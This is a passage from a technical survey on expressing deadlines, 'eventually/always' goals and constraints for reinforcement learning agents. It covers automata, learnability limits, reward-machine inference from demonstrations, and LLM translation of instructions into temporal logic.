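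A threshold also lets different people make separate decisions. A regulator can limit violations without knowing what a late delivery costs, and the operator can't override the limit by claiming that punctuality is very valuable. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, by Roy, Girgis and colleagues, argues for constraints on similar practical grounds, since a single reward often leads to behaviour that its designer did not foresee. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds that keeping safety separate from the reward prevents an agent from achieving high performance through harmful behaviour.

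These are good reasons to allow caps, and a goal that breaks independence can still be coherent, though the agent may have to randomise and then stick to the result. The odd valuation is easier to fix, because the multiplier shows how many punctual deliveries are lost under a given cap for each violation avoided. Tightening the original cap from 1% to 0.9% lowers the on-time rate from 0.7 to 0.69, so ten punctual deliveries are lost for each violation avoided. In the version where the fast route barely helps, the loss is only a quarter of a delivery, a sign that the cap is too loose. A designer can combine the cap with a fixed penalty of, say, 5 per violation. The robot then ignores the fast route when it barely helps, but still uses it a quarter of the time when it helps a lot.

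## Goals with no end date, "eventually" and "forever"

A designer may want to set a goal without a deadline, such as that the cleaning robot eventually docks, or that it stays dry for as long as it runs. In LTL, these goals are written F *dock* and G *dry*. No fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the robot meets either one.

Goals on runs that never end can also combine the two operators. If the robot can leave its dock again, G F *dock* requires it to keep coming back forever. F G *dry* requires it to stay dry from some point on, however often it got wet before. Yang and colleagues write the task of swinging up a pendulum and holding it there as F G *up*.

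### Automata for runs that never end

An automaton on finite runs accepts a run if it is in an accepting state at the end. An infinite run has no end, so acceptance has to depend on what keeps happening. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it visits at least one accepting state infinitely often:

| Goal | How the automaton changes state | Accepting state |
|---|---|---|
| F *dock* | From "waiting" to "done" at the first docking, then stays | Done |
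| G *dry* | From "intact" to "broken" at the first wet step, then stays | Intact |
| G F *dock* | To "docked" after each step in the dock, to "away" after any other | Docked |
| F G *dry* | From "watching" to "committed" at a guessed moment, then to "failed" at the next wet step | Committed |

The automaton for F G *dry* needs the guess. Without it, the automaton would have to visit an accepting state after some long enough dry spell. The robot could then get wet, start another dry spell, and repeat this forever, so the automaton would accept a run with infinitely many wet steps.

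The goals that Büchi automata can express are called ω-regular (omega-regular), and they include every LTL formula. In the product of automaton and environment, the agent makes the automaton's guesses as extra actions. With some automata, this lowers the agent's best chance of success, because a good guess would require knowing the future. Automata without this problem are called "good for MDPs". *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) notes that every ω-regular goal has such an automaton.

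If the designer knows the environment's probabilities, standard algorithms can compute the best policy. They find parts of the product where the agent can stay forever and keep visiting accepting states, then maximise the probability of reaching one of them. The difficulties start when the agent has to learn the probabilities.

### Why satisfaction probability jumps

Suppose the robot stands on a dry cell next to the water. "Wait" leaves it where it is, and "forward" takes it into the water. A policy chooses "forward" with a small probability η at every step. The chance of staying dry for *n* steps is (1 − η)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the robot eventually gets wet with probability 1 if η is above zero. If η is zero, it stays dry forever.

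| η | Probability of G *dry* | Probability of staying dry for 100 steps | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column gives the expected discounted penalty when the first wet step incurs a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.99. It equals η/(1 − γ(1 − η)), which shrinks smoothly to zero as η does. Discounted reward always behaves like this, because rewards far in the future add almost nothing to the return, and a tiny change in the policy has only a tiny effect on the earlier steps.

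Small errors in a model of the environment cause the same jump. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment where one action keeps the agent safe forever and another always leads to failure. In a slightly wrong model, the safe action has a tiny chance of failing at each step, so repeating it forever is certain to fail, while the bad action has a tiny chance of leading to permanent safety. An agent that plans with this model picks the bad action and always fails, however small the error.

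Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one that depends on the full history, makes the right policy optimal for "eventually" or "always" under all transition probabilities. Suppose one route docks at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise never, while another docks with probability 0.001 at every step. The slow route is certain to dock eventually, but if docking earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, it is worth 0.09 and the fast route is worth 0.9. A high enough γ would rank these two routes correctly, but it would still rank an even slower route below the fast one if that route were slow enough.

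Without discounting, a single reward of 1 for docking has an expected value equal to the probability of F *dock*. A long-run average also works if the agent earns 1 at every step after it has docked. For G F *dock*, Alur and colleagues show that averages are not enough. Suppose one option gives the robot a 0.9 probability of docking at every step forever and a 0.1 probability of never docking again, while another lets it dock once every 1,000 steps for certain. A reward of 1 per docking gives expected averages of 0.9 and 0.001, but only the second option is certain to satisfy the goal. They prove that every finite reward machine that reads only the docking events fails in some environment of this kind. In 2021 they left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states could succeed.

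### What an agent can learn with a guarantee

Yang and colleagues study probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees, with error ε and confidence 1 − δ. They prove that an LTL goal has such a guarantee exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the goal is met.

Their proof uses a pair of environments. Each has a starting state *g* and two states, *h* and *q*, that the agent can never leave:

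| | Action *a* in *g* | Action *b* in *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | To *h* with probability *p*, otherwise stays | To *q* with probability *p*, otherwise stays |
| Environment 2 | To *q* with probability *p*, otherwise stays | To *h* with probability *p*, otherwise stays |

The goal is F *h*. An agent that always takes the right action reaches *h* with certainty, however small *p* is, and one that always takes the wrong action never does. To tell the environments apart, the agent has to see at least one transition out of *g*. In *N* interactions, the chance of this is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is one in a million and the agent has 1,000 interactions, this bound is about 0.1%.

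In the other 99.9% of cases, the agent has seen only *g* and can only guess. Randomizing at every step doesn't help, because any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so a policy that almost always succeeds in one almost always fails in the other.

For 90% confidence, the agent needs at least 1.6 million interactions. If *p* were one in a billion, it would need at least 1.6 billion. Both versions have three states and two actions, so no number of interactions calculated only from the environment's size and the desired accuracy is enough for every *p*. The proof holds even for agents that can test any action in any state on demand.

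With a deadline of 100 steps and *p* still at one in a million, the right action reaches *h* in time with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001, and the wrong action never does. Choosing wrongly lowers the probability of success by at most about 0.0001, compared with 1 when there was no deadline. If the designer accepts an error of 0.001, either action is good enough, so the agent doesn't need to learn anything.

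More generally, a single transition with probability *p* can change the result of an *H*-step episode by at most about *Hp*, so it matters only if *p* is at least about ε/*H*. The agent is then likely to see it in a reasonable number of attempts. With *H* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is one in 10,000, and the agent has a 95% chance of seeing a transition with that probability at least once in 30,000 attempts.

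The deadline makes missing *h* matter less, because even the best policy almost always fails to get there within 100 steps. But *h* is no easier to find, so this guarantee doesn't help a designer who needs the robot to reach it.

The same pair of environments works for G ¬*q*, "never enter *q*", and Yang and colleagues adapt it to every other goal that can't be settled within a fixed number of steps. Each such goal has a repeating pattern that would determine whether the goal is met if it continued forever, but a later event can always change the outcome. For F *dock*, the pattern is staying away from the dock. The agent repeats this pattern, as it stays in *g* above, and one action leads out to success with a tiny probability while the other leads to failure.

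They also tested several published learning algorithms. On the example above, they tried five values of *p* from 0.1 down to 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. For every *p* in the results they plot, the chance of learning a nearly optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew. But the number of samples needed for a 90% chance increased steeply as *p* fell, so a designer who doesn't know *p* can't tell when the agents have finished learning.

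### An early translation that failed

Most of these algorithms reward the agent for visiting accepting states. In 2014 Dorsa Sadigh and others tried this with Rabin automata, which researchers had long used to check such goals in known environments. A Rabin automaton has pairs of state sets, with one set in each pair called red and the other green. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the red states only finitely often and some green state infinitely often. Later work showed that their translation into rewards was incorrect, and Hahn and colleagues proved that no translation of this kind can work.

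Suppose a robot starts in a hall, visits room A or room B, returns to the hall and chooses again, forever. Its goal is to stop visiting at least one of the rooms eventually. A Rabin automaton can express this with three states, one for each place, and two pairs:

- Red: room A. Green: the hall.
- Red: room B. Green: the hall.

Always choosing A succeeds, and so does always choosing B, so a correct reward must make both policies optimal. Both actions are then optimal in the hall, so a robot that tosses a coin to choose between them on every visit is optimal too. But that robot keeps visiting both rooms and fails with certainty. The patrol robot that could circle a building in either direction had the same mixing problem.

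The proof covers discounted sums, totals, averages and every other objective for which mixing optimal stationary policies gives another optimal policy. The result holds even if the rewards are tailored to the particular environment, as long as they depend only on the automaton's state. Hahn and colleagues also explain it by reversing the goal. If the rewards worked, their negatives would teach a robot to visit both rooms infinitely often, but a deterministic robot needs memory to alternate between them.

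A Büchi automaton avoids the problem because the robot must commit to "no more A" or "no more B". The state records this commitment, so the robot knows which room to avoid. Parity automata, which give each state a number and accept if the highest number that recurs forever is odd, also work. However, converting a Rabin automaton into a parity automaton can increase its size factorially.

### Rewards that are right only in the limit

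In 2019 Ernst Moritz Hahn and others found a way to translate Büchi automata into rewards. After each visit to an accepting state, the episode ends with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it ends. A run with infinitely many such visits earns the reward with probability 1, while a run with only a few rarely earns it if ζ is close to 1.

How close it has to be depends on the environment. Suppose a loop passes through an accepting state on every round, but each round ends in a dead end with probability *p*. The agent is certain to reach the dead end, so the loop never satisfies the goal. Its expected reward is nevertheless

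(1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ + ζ*p*).

With ζ = 0.99 and *p* at one in a million, this is 0.9999, so the agent would prefer the loop to a policy that satisfies the goal with probability 0.5. To reverse that preference, ζ must exceed 1/(1 + *p*), or about 0.999999. The reward then arrives only about once in a million accepting visits, which makes learning very slow.

Alur and colleagues note that the required ζ depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so in practice designers pick a large default value. They find the same dependence in a 2020 method by Alper Bozkurt and others, which uses one discount factor in accepting states and a higher one elsewhere. Yang and colleagues conjecture that an agent can learn either kind of goal with a PAC guarantee once the designer has fixed the settings. But the guarantee would apply to the relaxed goal, and a designer could not tell how far that was from the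 original. Shao (2025) writes in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that existing methods with optimality guarantees are impractical because their settings are unclear and they need too many samples.

### Discounting the logic itself

Another response is to change what "eventually" and "always" mean. In the discounted LTL that Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study, a formula has a value between 0 and 1, and each temporal operator has a discount factor λ:

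- F *dock* is worth λⁿ if the robot first docks at step *n*, and 0 if it never docks.
- G *dry* is worth 1 − λⁿ if the robot first gets wet at step *n*, and 1 if it stays dry.

In the pair of environments above, with λ = 0.99 and *p* at one in a million, the wrong action now gives "never enter *q*" an average value of about 0.9999. The loss from choosing it is therefore about the same as with the 100-step deadline. Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL has a PAC learning algorithm that needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities.

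The algorithm ignores everything after step T, the first step at which λᵀ falls below ε. For λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, T is 459. The state has to include the full history of labels, and even with a single yes-or-no label, there are about 10¹³⁸ possible histories of that length. So the theorem shows that learning is possible in principle, but the construction is not practical.

If all operators share one discount factor, a finite reward machine can reproduce the formula's value exactly. If the factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In one example, the agent leaves its starting state after a random number of steps, then decides how long to stay in a second state before moving permanently to a final one. The formula rewards an early, long stay in the second state but also a quick arrival in the final state, and the values of these two parts decay at different rates. With factors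 of 0.9 and 0.99, the best stay is about 74 steps if the agent left the starting state after one step, 127 if it left after ten and 475 if it left after fifty. The agent therefore has to remember how long it spent in the starting state, which has no upper limit.

The larger drawback is that discounting changes what formulas mean. "Eventually dock" becomes "dock as soon as possible", and "always stay dry" becomes "stay dry for as long as possible", which brings back the problems of using discounting for deadlines. Discounting also allows trade-offs between parts of a formula. "Always stay dry and eventually get wet" is a contradiction in LTL, so its satisfaction probability is 0, but in discounted LTL with λ = 0.99, a robot that stays dry for 69 steps and then drives into the water achieves a value of about 0.5.

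A fixed horizon would also restore learnability, but it would erase other distinctions between goals. Alur and colleagues note that on a run with a last step, G F *dock* and F G *dock* both mean only that the robot is in the dock at the end.

### Knowing the smallest probability

A designer can keep the original goal by supplying information about the environment. A 2014 algorithm by Tomáš Brázdil and others has a PAC guarantee if the designer states the smallest nonzero transition probability. If that probability is 0.001 and an action can lead out of a state, an agent that tries the action 2,995 times has at least a 95% chance of seeing this happen. An agent that hasn't seen it by then can fairly safely conclude that the action never leads out.

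This is reasonable for a board game with known dice, but less reasonable for a robot whose wheels fail once in a million steps. If the designer states 0.001 and the true value is one in a million, the agent will probably conclude that neither action ever leaves *g*, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Yang and colleagues also mention a 2019 algorithm by Pranav Ashok and others that works within a time budget and returns the error bound it has reached. It too relies on a known lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities, and the error bound may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

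### Average reward without resets

Many learning algorithms restart the environment after each episode, which is a poor fit for goals about a run that never ends. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which the agent learns during one uninterrupted run and maximises its average reward per step.

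Their method requires the agent to be able to get from any state of the environment to any other. This rules out the pair of environments above, where entering *q* is irreversible. The goal must also be one that can still be met whatever has happened so far. F *dock*, G F *dock* and F G *dry* qualify, but G *dry*, the simplest maintenance constraint, doesn't, because a single wet step violates it permanently.

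Even in such an environment, the automaton can get stuck. If the robot commits to staying dry and then gets wet, the automaton for F G *dry* stays in "failed" for the rest of the run, and the agent learns nothing more about success. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton to its starting state while the robot stays where it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and a penalty for each reset. Resets don't prevent the run from satisfying the goal as long as they eventually stop.

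The penalty for resets has to be large enough that the agent eventually stops needing them. Suppose the robot should eventually stay dry for good and also keep returning to its dock. On a dry loop, it docks once every 1,000 steps, for an average reward of 0.001 per step. On a wetter loop, it docks four times in every ten steps but also gets wet once and needs a reset. With a penalty of 1, the wetter loop averages (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3, so the agent prefers a policy that never satisfies the goal. The penalty has to be about 4 to prevent this. Kazemi and colleagues prove that a sufficient penalty always exists, but its size depends on how rarely a failing policy resets, which depends on the unknown environment. With a suitable penalty, the agent converges to an optimal policy in the limit, but with no bound on the number of samples.

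In experiments without environment resets, they compared their method with the 2019 and 2020 methods. For each method and task, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained with each for 10 million steps. On many tasks, neither older method worked with any combination. On every task, the new method satisfied the goal with probability 1 with at least one combination. This is a weak test, because a designer without a model of the environment couldn't easily tell which combination had succeeded.

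They then tuned all three methods by hand on ten tasks and allowed the older ones to reset the environment. The new method was the fastest on three tasks and the slowest on three others. On a small frozen lake, it took 1 second, while the older methods took 10 and 20. On a grid with 1,296 states, it took 16 seconds, while the others each took about 3. A reset penalty of 1 was enough for eight tasks, but one needed 150.

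Kazemi and colleagues also consider an agent that has to satisfy such a goal and, subject to that, earn as much average reward as possible. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step of work away from its dock and has to dock infinitely often. If it works for *k* steps between visits, it averages *k*/(*k* + 2), so a larger *k* is always better. It can reach an average of 1 and still dock infinitely often by making each stretch of work longer than the last. No policy with finite memory can do this, but their method comes as close as the designer wants. On a two-state version of the problem, it achieved 0.999.

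The robot's behaviour is correct under G F *dock*, which puts no limit on the time between visits. A designer who wants the robot to recharge regularly has to set a maximum gap, such as 100 steps. A clock that restarts at each visit can track this rule, but in an endless run the rule must still hold forever, so the learnability theorem applies to it too.

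## Learning a deadline or a constraint from behaviour or instructions

In the methods described so far, a designer writes the goal down as a reward, a formula or a limit. Often, though, a learner has to infer the goal from demonstrations, comparisons between runs, or a sentence such as "deliver it by noon and keep the door locked". The usual tool is a reward model, a program trained to predict how good some behaviour is. Subramani and colleagues point out that many reward models take a single transition as input, which assumes that a Markov reward can express the goal.

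### One score for each transition

In the walk-or-shortcut task, the agent had to reach a goal by step 4 and arrived in state *s* with either three steps left or one. Suppose an expert walks with three steps left and takes the shortcut with one left. Each demonstration contains one decision in *s*, so half of the decisions are "walk" and half are "shortcut".

Many methods assume that experts choose better actions more often. Under this assumption, the Markov reward that best fits the demonstrations makes the two actions equally good in *s*. An agent that copies the demonstrations by choosing each action half the time reaches the goal on time with probability 0.60, compared with 0.75 for the expert and 0.69 for an agent that always takes the shortcut. If 60% of the demonstrations had reached *s* late, the fitted reward would favour the shortcut, and an agent maximising it would take the shortcut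 even with three steps left.

Feedback on whole episodes doesn't help a model learn about timing if the model still adds up a separate score for each position. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built a task in which each step in a treasure zone gives a reward of −1 up to step 50 and +1 afterwards. The state contains only the agent's position. Suppose one episode spends its first ten steps in the zone and the rest outside, and another visits the same positions in reverse order, ending with ten steps in the zone. Their returns are −10 and 10. A model that scores only positions gives both the same total, so it can't learn which one a person prefers.

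Early and colleagues predicted each reward from the latest step and a small memory, which a neural network learns to update at every step. In a task where treasure counts only after the agent has collected a key, the mean squared error in predicted returns was 7.8 when each step was scored on its own and 0.4 with the memory. In the treasure-zone task, the memory values lay along a curve that thinned out around step 50, so the network had in effect learned to track time.

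These experiments used exact returns calculated by a program. People give noisier labels, and their judgements depend on the history of a run in ways that the task does not. For example, they may give too much weight to the end of a run. A model with memory can learn that bias as if it were part of the task.

### Formulas that explain the demonstrations

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) learned a yes-or-no condition on whole trajectories, partly because a learned reward can stop producing the intended behaviour when the environment changes. They fitted a reward to demonstrations of a robot that recharges while avoiding lava, and an agent maximising this reward did the same. When they removed one charging tile, an agent maximising the same reward went through the lava.

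Their method prefers conditions that the expert satisfies much more often than an agent acting at random. If a share *a* of *n* demonstrations satisfies a condition, and a share *b* of random runs does, the condition's probability is roughly proportional to exp(*nD*), where

*D* = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)),

as long as *a* is at least *b*. Suppose ten demonstrations all reach the dock by step 9:

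| Condition | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random runs that satisfy it | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock by step 10 | 100% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Dock by step 20 | 100% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Dock by step 100 | 100% | 80% | 0.2 |

The first condition is about a million times as probable as the second. A deadline of step 9 would score higher still, even if the expert had until noon and liked to be early. Successful demonstrations show that a deadline is no earlier than the latest arrival, but they don't show how much later it might be.

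Labelled failures give the other limit. If docking at step 9 counts as a success and docking at step 15 as a failure, the deadline is between 9 and 14. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) reduces learning from demonstrations to a series of problems of this kind, such as finding a small automaton that agrees with a set of labelled strings. A learner that prefers small automata would again choose step 9, because counting to a later step takes more states.

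Long episodes make the calculations slow. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, reduced the running time of a related method from exponential to polynomial in the episode's length.

### What experts avoid

On the cleaning robot's floor, the water route had the higher expected return. If an expert who maximises this return still takes the dry route, the water is probably off limits. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) ranks possible constraints by how likely they are given the demonstrations. It also describes an earlier method by Chou and others, which samples trajectories that would have scored better than the expert's.

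This reasoning works only where breaking the rule would have led to a higher reward. If no good route crosses a forbidden tile in a far corner, behaviour gives no evidence that the tile is forbidden.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes inverse constraint learning, in which the learner finds a good policy for the known reward, then fits a classifier that separates the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. The classifier becomes the constraint for the next policy. It labels each state separately, so it can learn "stay out of the water" but not "don't enter the kitchen after the workshop", because the expert sometimes visits both rooms.

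The reward may also be unknown, and experts may differ. If one expert walks around a carpet and another crosses it, the first may be following a preference rather than a constraint. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) therefore groups the demonstrations and learns separate preferences for each group, along with constraints that all groups share. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and uses active learning to try to reduce the number.

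### A reward machine from raw trajectories

A reward machine can represent both the stages of a task and its constraints, but most methods for learning one need more than the expert's behaviour. In *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), Toro Icarte and colleagues learned machines from an agent's own experience, including its rewards and labelled events. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) used no rewards but still relied on labels. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires the labels to preserve enough information to determine the reward. If no label records whether a door is locked, a machine that reads only labels can't learn the constraint that it stay locked.

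Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer the labels as well. Their learner is given a model of the environment, an upper limit on the number of machine states, and the expert's history policy, which is the probability of each action in each cell after any sequence of earlier cells. It is not given rewards, labels or machine states.

The method relies on pairs of histories that end in the same cell. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the machine must be in a different state after each. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. In the walk-or-shortcut task, the expert walks from *s* after a short delay and takes the shortcut after a long one, so the two delays must lead to different machine states.

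They give all these pairs to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. The values encode a label for each cell and the machine's next state for each combination of state and label. The main condition is that the two histories in every negative example end in different machine states. Existing methods can then find suitable rewards.

An optional condition is that repeating a label has no further effect. This suits tasks whose stages may take any amount of time, and it makes the search easier. A designer who suspects the task has a deadline must leave this condition out, because a machine that counts steps has to change state even when the label stays the same.

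Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than |S| × *u*² rule out no further machines, where |S| is the number of cells and *u* is the limit on machine states. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most |S| × *u*² combinations of a cell and the two machines' states, so a longer history must repeat one. Removing the steps between the repeats leaves the final combination unchanged. Any mistake in the candidate that a pair of long histories would expose therefore also shows up in a shorter pair.

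For 16 cells and four machine states, this length is 256. A machine that counts to 100 needs about 100 states, which raises the length to 160,000. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with their length, so the method is poorly suited to long deadlines.

### Why several machines fit

Shehab and colleagues tested the method on a 4 × 4 grid where the robot sometimes slips. In one task, the expert patrolled four rooms in a fixed order. With histories of up to nine steps, the solver found 36 machines. These were all the same machine under different names, because the three states other than the initial one can be swapped in six ways, and so can three of the four labels.

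Short histories leave candidates that differ in more than their names. In the other task, the robot had to go back and forth between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. Histories of three steps left more than 150,000 candidates, while histories of nine steps left only 12, which again differed only in their names.

A learner cannot distinguish some tasks from behaviour alone, however much it sees. If the only way to the drop-off point leads through the pickup point, "pick up, then drop off" and "go to the drop-off point" produce identical behaviour. Shehab and colleagues call the machines for such tasks policy-equivalent and accept any of them, preferring the one with the fewest states. But the equivalence holds only for a particular environment. If someone opens a second door to the drop-off point that bypasses the pickup point, a robot with the simpler machine may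 arrive without the parcel.

To avoid collecting every history, Shehab and colleagues let the learner choose what to ask. It looks for a pair of histories that about half of a sample of candidates treat as different, and checks how the expert acts after each. If the expert's behaviour differs, about half of the candidates drop out. If it doesn't, none do, because an expert may act the same way in two different machine states. On the patrol task, the two approaches compare as follows:

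| | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

With samples of 200 candidates, 29 of 30 trials reached the correct set of 36 machines by length 13. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average.

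The main obstacle to practical use is estimating the history policy. The patrol task has 382,000 histories of up to nine steps. Seeing each one 100 times would take at least four million demonstrations, and the estimated probabilities would still contain errors. A small error can look like a real difference in behaviour and cause the machine to store irrelevant information. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundational step and suggest using statistical methods that tolerate such errors.

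### From a sentence to a formula

Instructions can state a deadline directly, but they are often ambiguous. If it is now 9 a.m. and time runs in minutes, "deliver it by noon and keep the door locked" could mean either of these:

- F *delivered* with the window [0, 180], and G *locked*
- F *delivered* with the window [0, 180], and *locked* U *delivered*

The first requires the door to stay locked forever, while the second allows the robot to unlock it after the delivery.

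A translator also has to link each phrase to a condition that the robot can check. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), the best system translated every sentence in three new datasets correctly when placeholders had already replaced phrases such as "drop off the long chair". When it also had to handle the phrases, its accuracy was between 46% and 60%. Even the 46%, for a warehouse, seems too high, because no model linked all the phrases correctly in more than 13% of the warehouse sentences. The 46% matches the share of formulas that correctly classified one good and one bad example run, and a wrong formula can pass that test.

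Newer language models translate short requirements well. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement and defining its basic statements badly.

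Another frequent error was a formula that could be true even when the system broke the rule. One requirement permitted a manual override except under two special conditions, and the models got it right on only 17% of first attempts. A typical answer was "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted", which doesn't prohibit the override when one of the conditions holds. Similarly, "if a delivery is under way, the door is unlocked" allows the door to be unlocked at other times.

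Models can misread other small words too. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) found that GPT-4o, an older model, read "unless" in an aerospace requirement as a plain "not" and left out the implied "until".

Turning an instruction with a deadline into a formula also requires getting the numbers and units right. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, built a benchmark of 28,880 English and Chinese requirements in which, for example, "within half an hour" has to become a window of [0, 1800] seconds. On the English requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the reference formula 26% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 22% of the time. Exact matching is too strict, though, because different formulas can mean the same thing. When people checked 100 English answers for meaning, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53%, the same as a small model that Ye and colleagues had trained to use tools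 for calculations.

Of GPT-5.4's errors, 40% involved an invented temporal operator and 35% a wrong number or unit. For instance, it translated "surges past 75 amperes" as the moment the current crosses 75, but the requirement applied whenever the current was above 75.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces text generation with fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one. A program assembles the answers into a formula, so the result is always valid LTL. On a new benchmark for a mine rover, the translator made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model and used about a tenth of the running time and energy. But a valid formula can still have the wrong meaning, and a fixed list of questions covers only the kinds of rule its designer expected.

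*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that a planner's guarantee of correctness depends on the translated formula and on how its terms map to the world. A robot can therefore perfectly satisfy the wrong formula. The person who gave the instruction could catch some of these errors by judging example runs, especially those where two possible translations disagree. In the locked-door example, one such run would have the robot unlock the door just after the delivery.

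### Grading a whole transcript

A language-model agent's input is usually the transcript so far, including its earlier actions and their results. If that transcript is the state, a reward can depend on anything in it and still be Markov. However, the number of states is then enormous, and few of them ever occur twice.

Ye and colleagues use such a reward to train their translator. They grade the final formula and each intermediate step, such as a unit conversion. A correct step earns 1 if the final formula is right and 0.5 if the formula is wrong, but 0 if any earlier step was wrong. If the second of three steps is wrong and so is the formula, the steps earn 0.5, 0 and 0, even if the third is a correct conversion unrelated to the mistake.

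Assigning credit to individual steps is therefore still difficult. Ye and colleagues list many possible causes of a wrong formula, from choosing the wrong tool to misusing a correct result. Their full method reached 51% on the English test, against 42% for a version trained only on final answers. But it also added explicit reasoning and tools, so this comparison doesn't show how much the step rewards helped.

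The grader also needs a precise goal. Ye and colleagues had a reference formula for every training example, but a grader given only the sentence about the parcel must first work out what "keep the door locked" means. It also needs a transcript with enough detail to check that goal. A transcript without timestamps can't show whether the parcel arrived by noon, and one that records only the door's final state can't show whether it stayed locked.

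## When a sum of rewards is enough, and how the cases compare

So far, each goal has needed its own argument for why a reward fails. A theorem by Bowling and colleagues can replace most of these arguments with a single test. It covers preferences between lotteries over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of steps, each an observation and an action. A Markov reward can represent such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies the four axioms of expected utility and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. The discount factor γ can depend on the step.

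### The fifth axiom

Suppose history A is better than history B. Now let the same step *t* happen before each of them. The fifth axiom requires "*t*, then A" to be better than "*t*, then B" by γ(*t*) times the original difference, where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on *t*.

A preference has no built-in unit for measuring differences, so Bowling and colleagues express the axiom with lotteries. When γ(*t*) = 1, a fair coin toss between "*t*, then A" and B must be as good as one between "*t*, then B" and A. The lotteries differ only in whether the step delays A or B, and the agent must not care which, even if A is far better than B. For a smaller γ(*t*), each lottery gives the delayed history probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)) and the other history probability γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)).

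The proof is short. The four basic axioms provide a utility *u* for each history. Shift it so that the empty history has utility 0, and let *r*(*t*) be the utility of *t* on its own. Applying the fifth axiom with an empty B then gives

*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*).

Repeating this for every step turns the utility of a history into a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the discounts of all earlier steps. Conversely, any sum of this form satisfies the axiom.

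The equation gives a practical test. For any step *t*, if we plot each history's utility with *t* in front against its utility without *t*, all the points must lie on one straight line with a slope between 0 and 1.

### Deadlines fail and maintenance passes

Bowling and colleagues don't apply their theorem to deadlines or maintenance constraints, but the following results can be derived from it.

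Suppose the robot has to dock within two steps. A history has utility 1 if the robot does so and 0 otherwise.

| History | Utility | Utility with an idle step in front |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 1 | 1 |
| Idle, then dock | 1 | 0 |

The two histories are equally good, but adding an idle step at the start makes only the second one late. The quantity *r*(idle) + γ(idle) × 1 would have to equal both 1 and 0, so no reward works, even with a discount that varies from step to step. The same contradiction arises for longer deadlines. It disappears if the state includes a clock, because docking at step 2 and docking at step 3 can then earn different rewards.

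A sum of rewards can express a single maintenance constraint if the discount can vary from step to step. Let a history have utility −1 if the robot ever gets wet and 0 otherwise. Adding a dry step to the start of a history leaves its utility unchanged, so a dry step has reward 0 and discount 1. Adding a wet step makes the utility −1 whatever follows, so a wet step has reward −1 and discount 0. The failure flag is unnecessary because the discount of 0 removes the effect of everything after the first violation.

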